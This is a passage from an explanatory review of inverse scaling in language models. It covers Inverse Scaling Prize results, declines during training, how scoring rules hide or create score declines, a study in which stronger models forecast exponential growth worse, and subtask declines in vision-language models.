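"U-shaped" here means that performance stopped declining and partly recovered, not that the largest model caught up with the smallest. With the original prompts, the 540B model beat the 1B model on only three tasks: Sig Figs, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The labels are also a little arbitrary. Prompt Injection counts as declining although its loss fell from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models, reversing about a quarter of its earlier rise. Memo Trap counts as U-shaped after performance recovered by about two-fifths of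 its earlier drop.

The correct answer to every item in the Modus Tollens task is "yes". The 1B model scored 100% and the 8B model 0%, the scores they would get if the 1B model always answered "yes" and the 8B model always answered "no". On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, two such models would both score 50%. The drop from 100% to 0% is therefore poor evidence that the larger model was worse at logic.

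Wei and colleagues propose that every prize task combines a true task with a distractor task. Small models can do neither, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, which gives the wrong answer, so they score below chance. The largest models can do the true task and ignore the distractor.

The Hindsight Neglect scores fit this account well. Suppose a model applies the expected-value rule to a share q of the items, applies the easy rule to a share p, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is q + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (q − p)/2. To match the reported scores, p would have to exceed q by 0.6 in the 8B model, which scored 20%, and q would have to exceed p by more than 0.75 in the 540B model, which scored 88%. The 1B and 62B models scored 47% and 45%, so p and q must be nearly equal in both. That happens when a model guesses on every item, but also when it applies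 each rule to about half of them, so two models with quite different abilities could get the same score.

Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly. After seeing almost any wrong answer, one can name a distractor to account for it, and the explanation gives no way to predict how large a model must be to recover. The contest's categories don't help much with this. By 540 billion parameters, performance had turned upward on two of the four tasks that the organisers attributed to distractors, and on two of the four that they attributed to strong priors.

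### Solved examples and step-by-step answers

If a distractor causes the declines, a solved example in which the true answer and the distractor's answer differ should help. Adding one such example made all four remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped, and the 540B model outscored the 1B model on eight tasks instead of three, though by only a point or two on NeQA and Memo Trap.

The choice of example mattered a lot, however. On Pattern Match Suppression, the 540B model scored 24% when Wei and colleagues drew a random example for each item, and 0.2% when they used the same example for every item.

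They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the example includes its reasoning and the model writes out its own steps before answering. The 540B model then outscored the 1B model on all ten tasks they tried, partly because the small model got worse. The 1B model's score on Resisting Correction fell from 93% to 1%, probably because it could not manage the longer format. The largest model also did worse on Sig Figs, scoring 73% with the fixed example alone and 33% when the example included reasoning. The scoring rule changed too, from comparing the probabilities of the options to matching the text the model wrote, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

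Still, some of the gains are too large for such details to explain. With the same fixed example, adding the reasoning raised the 540B model's score from 62% to 89% on NeQA and from 48% to 83% on Into the Unknown. The model could do much of what these tasks required, but its scores under the original test conditions did not show it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, showed a similar recovery in a different family of models. It scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5 had done progressively worse. According to McKenzie and colleagues, it was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown. On Memo Trap, however, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. A model could therefore recover on most of these tasks and keep declining on another. GPT-4 is several generations behind today's models, so Memo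 Trap may no longer be a problem.

### Decline during training

Comparing models of different sizes does not show whether a single model can get worse at a task as it learns. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) studied this question in *Emergent Inabilities?* using Pythia, a set of eight open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Michaelov and Bergen tested eight saved copies of each model on ten prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA.

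The 12B model got worse during training on eight of the twelve tasks. On five of these (both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression), larger models declined more than smaller ones. On Resisting Correction, only the 12B model declined, after having been among the best. Because the data and the design stay the same within a training run, differences between developers can't explain these results.

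The study could not have shown much of a recovery, though. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 12B model in full took about 2.2 × 10^22 operations. The 8B PaLM model took 3.7 × 10^22, and it was at or near the bottom of the U on several tasks. The whole Pythia experiment was therefore in the range of training compute where PaLM's scores were falling. It confirms the downward half of the curve but doesn't show whether the same models would have improved with more training.

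### Probability on the wrong options

The scoring rule also contributes, because a multiple-choice score depends on how the probability of the right option compares with those of the wrong ones. The score can therefore fall even while the right option becomes more probable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right option. The model is scored as correct if the other three options get 0.2 each, but as wrong if one of them gets the whole remaining 0.6.

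They measured how much this matters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of models. For each item in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and training computation. When the score was the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the items. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, it was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Accuracy was even less closely correlated with computation.

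The same thing could happen on Memo Trap. Suppose a small model gives "heavy" a probability of 0.002 and "fonder" 0.001, while a larger model gives "heavy" 0.01 and "fonder" 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The larger model gives the right word five times the probability, but it scores 0 and the small model scores 1.

This explains how a score can fall without the model losing anything it had. The failure is still real, since the larger model in the example would almost always write "fonder". The explanation also doesn't show why probability should gather on one particular wrong answer, which the distractor account tries to explain. Schaeffer and colleagues studied why benchmark scores are hard to predict, and they did not test the prize tasks. Irregular shifts in probability among the wrong options are enough to make a score unpredictable, but a steady decline requires a wrong option that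 keeps gaining probability.

### Opposite curves in one average

Ordinary benchmarks may contain similar declines that don't show in the average score. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. They divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each answer by −(1 − s)², where s is the probability the model assigned to the right option, divided by the total it assigned to all the options. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

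Scores on the hard questions fell and then rose as training computation increased, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. Among smaller models these changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Past a certain amount of computation, scores on both groups improved together and the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo suggest that this explains "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They found versions of the pattern on six tasks.

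One of the hard questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question said "does", and 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". All NeQA questions are negated in this way. In this respect a prize task is like the hard group on its own, because its designers kept only items on which the tempting answer is wrong. Reciting famous quotations from memory lowers scores on Memo Trap, but it would raise them on ordinary requests to finish a quotation. A benchmark that mixed items where the tempting answer is right with items where it is wrong could show little change in score as models get larger.

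Pooling therefore can't explain the declines in the contest, where the average itself fell. It may explain why such declines seldom show up elsewhere, but the evidence is weaker because Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them, then plotted the same models' scores. "Easy" thus means only that small models favoured the right option, sometimes by luck. The easiest group includes a question about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people could answer. If medium-sized models share some arbitrary preferences that the smallest ones lack, sorting by results would put questions where those preferences happened to be right in the easy group and questions where they were wrong in the hard group. Scores would then seem to rise with size in the easy group and fall in the hard group, even if the questions were equally difficult.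 A better test would measure difficulty another way, such as by how often people answer correctly.

The pattern also did not appear on ARC or on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations to complete. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, scores on the hardest groups of questions fell early and then stayed near zero. When they scored the right answer's probability without dividing by the total for the listed options, the declines disappeared on two of the tasks, arithmetic and questions in Persian. On those two, larger models had not become less likely to produce the right answer, but the probability of the wrong options had risen more, as Schaeffer and colleagues' account would predict.

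## Forecasting exponential growth: better models, worse forecasts

Changing the scoring rule could weaken or remove a decline on the multiple-choice tasks, but in forecasting it can reverse the trend. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as the number of new cases in an epidemic. More capable models scored better under one standard scoring rule and worse under another, even when both rules were applied to the same forecasts.

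The three researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which their 29 models ranged from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). In the rank correlations below, a negative value means that more capable models forecast worse.

### Forecasts of a simulated game

Forecasting benchmarks usually ask about real events, so evaluators must either wait for the answers or use past events that a model may have read about in training. Merrill and colleagues avoided both problems with FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade and fight wars. Computer players play each game, and the benchmark stops it at turn 60. The language model reads a long report on the game's current state and history, then forecasts what will happen at seven points from turn 90 to turn 270. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee,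 Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the benchmark. Lee and colleagues found that nine models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the report can't explain much of the forecasting error.

The questions cover a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. A binary question asks, for example, whether the Romans' treasury will be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. The matching continuous question asks how large the treasury will be, and the model answers with its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The 10th percentile, for instance, is the value that the model gives the outcome a 10% chance of falling below.

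In one game, the Afghani treasury grew from 148 gold at turn 40 to 279 at turn 60. By turn 270, it would reach about 217,000 if it kept growing by the same percentage each turn, but about 1,650 if it kept growing by the same amount. It might also collapse, since the treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the simulated games.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is the usual rule for binary questions:

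Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1.

Pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), it is:

- τ × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is above the forecast
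- (1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is below it

At the 90th percentile, each unit of undershoot costs nine times as much as a unit of overshoot. This makes sense because the outcome should rarely exceed that value. Suppose a bold forecaster puts the 90th percentile at 1,000 and a cautious one puts it at 300:

| 90th-percentile forecast | Loss if the outcome is 100 | Loss if the outcome is 900 |
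|---|---|---|
| Bold: 1,000 | 0.1 × 900 = 90 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Cautious: 300 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 0.9 × 600 = 540 |

If the low outcome has probability w, the bold forecast loses 90w + 10(1 − w) on average and the cautious one loses 20w + 540(1 − w). These are equal when 70w = 530(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.883, so the bold forecast is worse on average only if the low outcome occurs more than about 88% of the time. But a forecast can be too bold, since a 90th percentile of 100,000 would lose more than 9,900 whichever outcome occurred.

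The third rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), judges the whole forecast:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ outcome])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at or above the actual outcome and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?", so CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. Merrill and colleagues calculated CRPS by joining the five quantiles with straight lines.

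Two invented forecasts show how the Brier score and CRPS can disagree. Forecaster A gives a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 10,000. Forecaster B gives a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 1,000. The outcome is 100. On whether it would exceed 500, A has a Brier score of 0.16 and B has 0.25, so A did better. But A's CRPS is 0.16 × 9,900 = 1,584 and B's is 0.25 × 900 = 225, so B did better on that measure. They disagree because CRPS depends on how far A's high value was from the outcome, while the Brier score does not depend on how far above 500 it was.

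All three are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Both verdicts are valid, and which one matters more depends on the decision. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its capacity can use the Brier score at that threshold, but one deciding how many beds to buy needs to know how far cases will exceed capacity.

### Opposite trends from the same forecasts

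More capable models tended to have better CRPS at turn 90 (rank correlation +0.67) but worse CRPS at turn 270 (−0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). They tended to do better on the binary questions about the same games (+0.45).

The binary and continuous questions were separate items, so the difference might have come from the format. To rule this out, Merrill and colleagues converted the five-quantile forecasts into binary ones. For each quantity and turn, they used the median outcome across 55 games as a threshold and calculated the probability each forecast gave to exceeding it. On the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation with capability was +0.50 for the Brier scores of these derived forecasts and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts.

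The decline was worst at the top of the forecast range. The correlation for pinball loss at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the first horizon to −0.57 at the last, while the 10th percentile showed little trend. More capable models raised their upper estimates as the quantity grew, but did not move their lower ones to match.

The reversal also varied by quantity. At turn 270, the correlation was −0.46 for treasury and −0.36 for territory, but only −0.12 for population and −0.10 for number of cities. The correlation was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score, which has an upper limit. Excluding treasury, the correlation for quantities that often fall was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

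### Epidemics and straight lines

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics. They used the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Each day:

- new infections = β × S × I / N
- recoveries = γ × I

At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so the number infected grows by a factor of about 1 + β − γ each day. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.15, that is 15% a day. Later, a public-health intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and decline. The language models received 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.62 across 27 models.

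In one control, the series rose in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models forecast these series better, with a correlation of +0.61. In a second control, where the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. The appendices are inconsistent about the first control, describing it as null in one place and giving +0.52 in another, but none of these results is a reversal. A crash alone is therefore not enough to make more capable models forecast worse.

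The linear control also limits how large an error can be. A straight line that has risen from zero for 60 days reaches 4.5 times its day-60 level after another 210 days. Growth of 15% a day over the same 210 days multiplies a number by about 5.6 trillion, although the largest simulated population was one million. A model that extrapolates an exponential trend too far can therefore make a larger error on one series than it could on all the linear series combined. Merrill and colleagues did not test uninterrupted exponential growth, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of growth from the effect of the collapse.

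### Two sizes of Llama, before and after instruction training

The models in these comparisons differ in much more than capability. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of one open model, Llama 3.1. Two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each came as a base model and as an instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Each version received a row of numbers and continued it ten times, and the researchers calculated CRPS directly from the ten continuations. They used 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash. These were the losses 210 steps ahead:

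| Version | Epidemics, median loss | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.25 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 5.77 |

Although the trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme losses at both ends, the largest figure is still billions of times the population in any simulated epidemic. The four versions had similar losses on the epidemics when forecasting sixteen steps ahead.

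The comparison between base models is the clearest evidence that size itself can make such forecasts worse, because neither model had instruction training. The 405-billion-parameter model had 3.6 times the median loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. Instruction training made forecasts worse at both sizes. At 70 billion parameters, it did so mainly through extreme errors. The instruct model's loss was more than ten times the base model's on 41% of the epidemics, but its median loss was barely higher. At 405 billion parameters, forecasts for the typical epidemic also got worse.

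The experiment covers only one model family, and "instruction training" here combines several kinds of training that Meta does not release separately. People also don't normally ask for a forecast by giving a model bare numbers to continue.

### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave models real data, again as unlabelled numbers:

| Data | Series | Models | Correlation of CRPS with capability |
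|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, up to 210 days ahead | 60 countries | 30 | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | 19 metropolitan areas | 30 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations, up to 48 months ahead | 12 episodes | 30 | −0.59 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 state-seasons | 28 | −0.41 |
| US influenza, modern | 50 region-seasons | 27 | +0.14 |
| US influenza, 1919–1951 | explosive years only | 7 | +0.22 |

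The first three results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose data in which they knew the trend had broken. The house-price histories, for example, stop in December 2005, just before the crash. In the pinball example, the bold forecast is better unless the low outcome occurs more than 88% of the time. If every series in a dataset ends with the low outcome, the bold forecast scores worse every time, even if it was reasonable given the evidence available. The 19 metropolitan areas also went through the same national crash, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent tests.

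The measles data don't have this problem because they cover every US state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records and a peak of at least about 50 cases, whether or not the outbreak was severe. Models were given the first 12 weeks of a rising season. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, about zero at eight weeks, and −0.42 at 16 weeks. As in the game, the change was concentrated at the 90th percentile.

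Merrill and colleagues used influenza to test whether disease data in general cause the reversal. Before looking at either disease, they had specified that the trigger should be faster-than-linear growth with a risk of collapse. Influenza grows less explosively, and neither dataset showed a reversal. Both correlations are too imprecise to rule out a small reversal, especially the correlation based on seven models.

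### Do a few huge errors produce the reversal?

Merrill and colleagues tested whether the Brier score disagreed with CRPS because it used an unrepresentative threshold. For the measles forecasts at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55, while the correlation for CRPS was still −0.40.

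More capable models were better at judging whether cases would pass any given level within the range of most outcomes. Since CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, their worse CRPS scores must come mainly from thresholds outside this range, almost certainly above it, because they also gave some probability to numbers far higher than almost anything that happened.

Merrill and colleagues describe the trade-off differently, saying that raised upper estimates help in the rare seasons when cases soar and hurt in the more common ones when they don't. Their own figures fit this poorly. If forecasts were calibrated, 90% of outcomes would fall below their 90th percentile. In the measles data at 16 weeks, only 21% did, averaged over models. Most upper estimates were therefore too low, and those of more capable models tended to be closer to calibrated.

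Only 21% of outcomes fell below the forecast 90th percentile, so overshoots were a minority, and the pinball rule penalizes them only a ninth as much per unit as undershoots. To account for half the loss at that quantile, overshoots would have to be about 34 times as large as undershoots on average. Some were clearly enormous. The three Mistral models in the comparison, which were among the best forecasters, each had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each averaged more than 100,000. A model with a CRPS of 400 on every series but one would need a CRPS of about 133 million on that one to average 100,000.

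The average loss therefore depends more on how badly a model fails on its worst series than on how it usually performs. These failures matter to anyone who might act on the forecasts, and a benchmark that uses only one threshold would miss them. In the measles result, the more capable models were better at most of what the forecasts had to do but occasionally made extremely large errors, so "more capable models make worse forecasts" is too broad a description. The main evidence that rare errors don't explain the whole effect is that the median loss also rose in the 405B Llama results.

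### Differences between models and reasoning settings

The results across developers could still reflect differences other than capability, but the game result persisted in the obvious checks. For the quantities that often fall, adjusting for developer strengthened the correlation from −0.51 to −0.76, and among OpenAI's ten models alone it was −0.80. When the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release lineages, the correlation for all six quantities was −0.68.

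The measles result depends more on which models are included. Removing the three Mistral models, two of which were the same model under different names, halved the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20. But randomly keeping one model per lineage, which removes such duplicates, still gave a negative correlation in all 10,000 selections.

The capable models might also have forecast worse because they had little chance to reason. For the epidemics and the real data, Merrill and colleagues set reasoning effort to the minimum wherever they could. In the game, however, 11 models reasoned by default, and their final correlation was −0.56, stronger than the −0.42 for all models. With so few models, that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers also reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. This helped at some intermediate horizons, but it changed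 the correlation by less than 0.03 at 16 and 20 weeks. Minimal reasoning is therefore an unlikely cause, although they did not rerun all the models.

### Telling the model what the numbers are

A person who knew that a series showed measles cases would expect the outbreak to end. Unlabelled numbers withhold that knowledge, so the test conditions might be holding the capable models back. The effect of naming the data varied widely:

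- **COVID-19:** giving the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.
- **House prices:** naming the data raised the correlation by 0.86, enough to move it above zero.
- **Measles and artificial epidemics:** naming them raised the correlation by 0.36 and 0.24.
- **Hyperinflation:** naming the country and period made no difference.

Adding just one sentence that identified the measles series as data on a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among 23 models. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

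The COVID-19 improvement may come from recall rather than better forecasting. A model given the country and date could recall the real course of the pandemic from its training data, and more capable models probably recall more of it. The same applies to the housing crash. The measles sentence included no disease name, place or year, so it is better evidence that context helps.

Hyperinflation is the hardest case to explain, because the models had the relevant knowledge. Asked what was happening to each economy, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them. It still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

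Other work also suggests that models' stated forecasts don't use all the information available inside the models. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained simple predictors on the internal activity of forecasting models and got better-calibrated probabilities than the models stated. They did not study exponential growth, so their finding shows that such a gap can exist but doesn't explain the hyperinflation result.

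### A redesigned benchmark without the reversal

In November 2026, the same institute published a redesigned benchmark. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) describe it in a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same point so they could score a forecast against the range of possible outcomes instead of a single outcome. They tested 24 models, including newer ones with capability scores up to 162.

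This time, more capable models did better on continuous forecasts. The correlation between capability and forecasting performance was +0.59 in FreeCiv and +0.75 in simulated epidemics. In FreeCiv, it was positive at every horizon up to turn 210, where the earlier study had found −0.36. The forecasts were still poor, and in FreeCiv every model did worse than a simple rule that applied the changes seen in other games.

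The new study differs from the old one in several ways that could explain the change. Its continuous FreeCiv questions leave out the treasury, which had shown the strongest reversal, and include many about technologies and completed wonders. Its epidemic reports state that the data describe a disease, give the transmission parameters and put the population at 5,000. A model given that information should be unlikely to forecast millions of cases. The positive result is compatible with the earlier explanation, but it shows that the reversal depends on the questions and the information supplied, and is not a general weakness of capable models at forecasting epidemics or games.

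Lee and colleagues also found that, in the 1,339 measles series, outcomes exceeded the forecast 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks. With calibrated forecasts, this would happen 25% of the time. This is further evidence that the forecasts usually erred by being too low, and that the very high ones were exceptions.

### Scoring rules and sudden jumps in ability

Merrill and colleagues compare their result with an earlier dispute about scoring rules. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described emergent abilities as impossible to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden appearance of these abilities may be a mirage created by the metric. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, according to the summary of their case in *Agentic Large Language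 Models* (2026).

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model must get every token right. If four successive models have a 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 chance of getting each token right, their chances of getting the whole answer right are 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly between the second and third models, although accuracy per token rose by the same amount as between the first and second.

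The argument doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Performance began to improve only after a model became good enough at predicting text, whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. Wu and Lo's opposing trends on easy and hard questions could also produce a jump without an all-or-nothing score.

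The forecasting reversal requires a bigger difference between the scoring rules than the mirage does. Raising a probability to the tenth power changes the shape of the curve, but the model with the higher probability on any one question still gets the higher score. This kind of rescaling could not turn a rank correlation of +0.50 into −0.51. The two rules would have to score different parts of the same forecast. One scores the prediction of which side of a threshold the outcome will fall on, and the other also scores the prediction of how far from the threshold it might be.

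## Image-and-text models: averages that rise while subtasks fall

A benchmark's average can rise as models grow while scores on some of its subtasks fall. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for such declines in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The study used benchmarks that developers already rely on to compare models, whereas the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks because larger models did worse on them.

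Saxena and colleagues tested 19 open models from four families: six Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba, eight InternVL3.5 models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, three Gemma 3 models from Google and two Molmo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models range from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Every model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The benchmarks' own category labels, such as "Organic Chemistry", divide the questions into subtasks.

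### Counting the questions that flip

The method compares two models from the same family on one subtask. It counts the questions that the smaller model gets right and the larger one gets wrong, and subtracts the questions that flip the other way:

Net = (smaller right, larger wrong) − (smaller wrong, larger right)

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the result. A positive Net means that the smaller model did better.

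The largest Net in the study comes from Jigsaw, a subtask of the visual-perception benchmark BLINK. Each question shows a picture with a missing corner, and the model must choose which of two pieces fits. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model (4B) got 84% of the 150 questions right, and a 30-billion-parameter model (30B-A3B) got 60%. The larger model missed 45 questions that the smaller one got right, and the smaller one missed 9 that the larger one got right, so Net is 36. Dividing 36 by 150 gives the 24-point gap in accuracy.

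Saxena and colleagues counted a decline whenever Net was at least 5 on a subtask with at least 20 questions. They found 375 declines in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons, and by at least 5 questions in 5,000 of them.

### How many declines are more than noise?

A Net of 5 is a gap of 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions, but only 0.4 points on AI2D's 1,162 questions about food chains. The number of disagreements also matters. If two models are equally good, each has an even chance of winning any question on which they disagree. On Jigsaw, the smaller model won 45 of 54 disagreements, and a lead at least that large would happen by chance about once in 2.7 million tries. On the food-chain questions, InternVL3.5's 38B model beat its 241B model on 38 of 71 disagreements, and a lead at least that large would happen by chance nearly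 a third of the time.

By this test, 133 of the 375 declines have a p-value below 0.05 before any correction for the number of tests. Most of the others are small. Nearly half of all the declines have a Net between 5 and 7, and only a tenth of those reach p < 0.05. The rest of that group have a median of 26 disagreements. With 26 disagreements, two equally good models would produce a Net of at least 5 in the smaller one's favour about 16% of the time. At that rate, if about 2,300 of the 10,434 comparisons were between equally good models, chance alone would produce 375 apparent declines, though hardly any as large as the one on Jigsaw.

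Saxena and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results it accepts. The outcome depends on which tests it covers:

| Correction applied to | Declines that remain significant |
|---|---|
| No correction | 133 |
| The 375 declines | 54 |
| All 10,434 comparisons | 16 |

The figure of 54 is too high, because the 375 declines were already the comparisons in which the smaller model had done best. The figure of 16 corrects for that selection. Saxena and colleagues also ran the same test in the other direction, with the same correction, and found 2,478 significant improvements.

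The significant declines also overlap. Four of the eleven largest in the study involve the same low score by one model, InternVL3.5 30B-A3B, which scored lower than four smaller models on BLINK's Forensic Detection questions.

A decline that fails a strict test may still be real, since many subtasks are too small to give a clear result. Replication across model families offers another check. Thirteen subtasks show a decline in at least three of the four families, and one of them, Multi-view Reasoning, shows it in all four. Of the 222 subtasks large enough to count, 54 show at least one decline for Qwen3-VL, 76 for InternVL3.5, 21 for Gemma 3 and 20 for Molmo 2. If declines were independent across families, only about four subtasks would show them in three or more. The true expected number is somewhat higher, because subtasks with many questions have more chances to reach a Net of 5 in every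 family.

At least sixteen declines are therefore very probably real. A few dozen seems a fair guess for the total, and 375 is much too high.

### Does size cause the declines?

The models in a family differ in more than size, and size itself is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The "A3B" in 30B-A3B means that about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time, fewer than in the 4B model that beat it on Jigsaw, so that comparison alone is weak evidence that larger models do worse. But Qwen3-VL's 32B model, which uses all its parameters, scored 62% on Jigsaw, 22 points below the 4B model. When Saxena and colleagues excluded every mixture-of-experts model, 193 declines remained, and eight subtasks still showed declines in at least three families.

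Declines are rarer between models of extremely different sizes. Saxena and colleagues found 9 declines in 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, and none between InternVL3.5's 1B and 241B models. On most subtasks that show declines, scores rise and fall several times as models grow. This looks more like differences between particular models than a steady worsening with size.

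Models of different sizes may also differ in their training data, later tuning and vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. In 271 of the 375 declines, both models had the same type of encoder. Gemma 3 offers the cleanest comparison because all three sizes share one encoder with identical weights. Its 4B model still beat its 27B model by 39 points on ScienceQA's questions about basic economic principles. The encoder can't explain that gap, but differences in training data could.

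Some of the largest declines don't reflect a loss of skill, because the smaller model scored about what guessing would give. On Forensic Detection, which has four options, InternVL3.5's 2B model scored 23.5% in a rerun and the 30B-A3B model scored 2.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so something led the larger model to the wrong options. On Multi-view Reasoning, which asks whether a camera is moving left or right, Qwen3-VL's 8B model scored 51.9% and the 32B model scored 24.1%. A model can get three-quarters of such questions wrong only if it detects something about the movement and draws the wrong conclusion from it. The same thing happened on Hindsight Neglect, where models that had learned the wrong rule scored below models that guessed.

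Test conditions account for part of the gaps. Reversing the two options on Jigsaw cut the 4B model's Net advantage over the 32B model from 30 to 9. In the six large declines that Saxena and colleagues rechecked, rerunning the original prompts on different hardware changed Net by as much as 11, more than twice the threshold for counting a decline. The smaller model still stayed ahead in all 17 reruns.

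They also retested all 375 declines with a prompt that told both models to reason step by step. The median Net fell from 8 to 0. Ninety-six declines still met the threshold, while in 101 cases the larger model was now ahead by at least 5. Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole change, because results chosen for being extreme tend to shrink in any retest. The smaller model also became less accurate in 251 of the 375 cases. On BLINK, 42% of the declines persisted, compared with 8% on the test questions of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level subjects. This suggests that written reasoning helps less when the difficulty is seeing what is in the picture.

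Wrong answer keys are a smaller part of the explanation. Three of the researchers examined 127 flipped questions and judged by majority vote that 84% were real errors by the larger model and 16% had a wrong or debatable key. They had added extra questions that a language model flagged as doubtful, so the share of bad keys among all flipped questions may be lower.

### How an average hides a decline

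When every model answers the same questions, the change in the average is:

change in average = sum over subtasks of (subtask's share of questions × change in its score)

The score on a small subtask can therefore fall a long way without lowering the average much. MMT-Bench, a broad benchmark of visual tasks, has 3,127 questions, of which 100 are about driving. Qwen3-VL's largest model got 16 fewer driving questions right than the 32B model. That took only half a point off its MMT-Bench average, which was still 1.6 points higher than the 32B model's because the largest model did better on other questions. On one driving question, the largest model mistook a red traffic light for a yellow one, while the smallest model in the family answered correctly.

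The percentages of correct answers for all six Qwen3-VL models show how differently a whole benchmark and one of its parts can behave:

| Questions | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMT-Bench | 60.2 | 67.3 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
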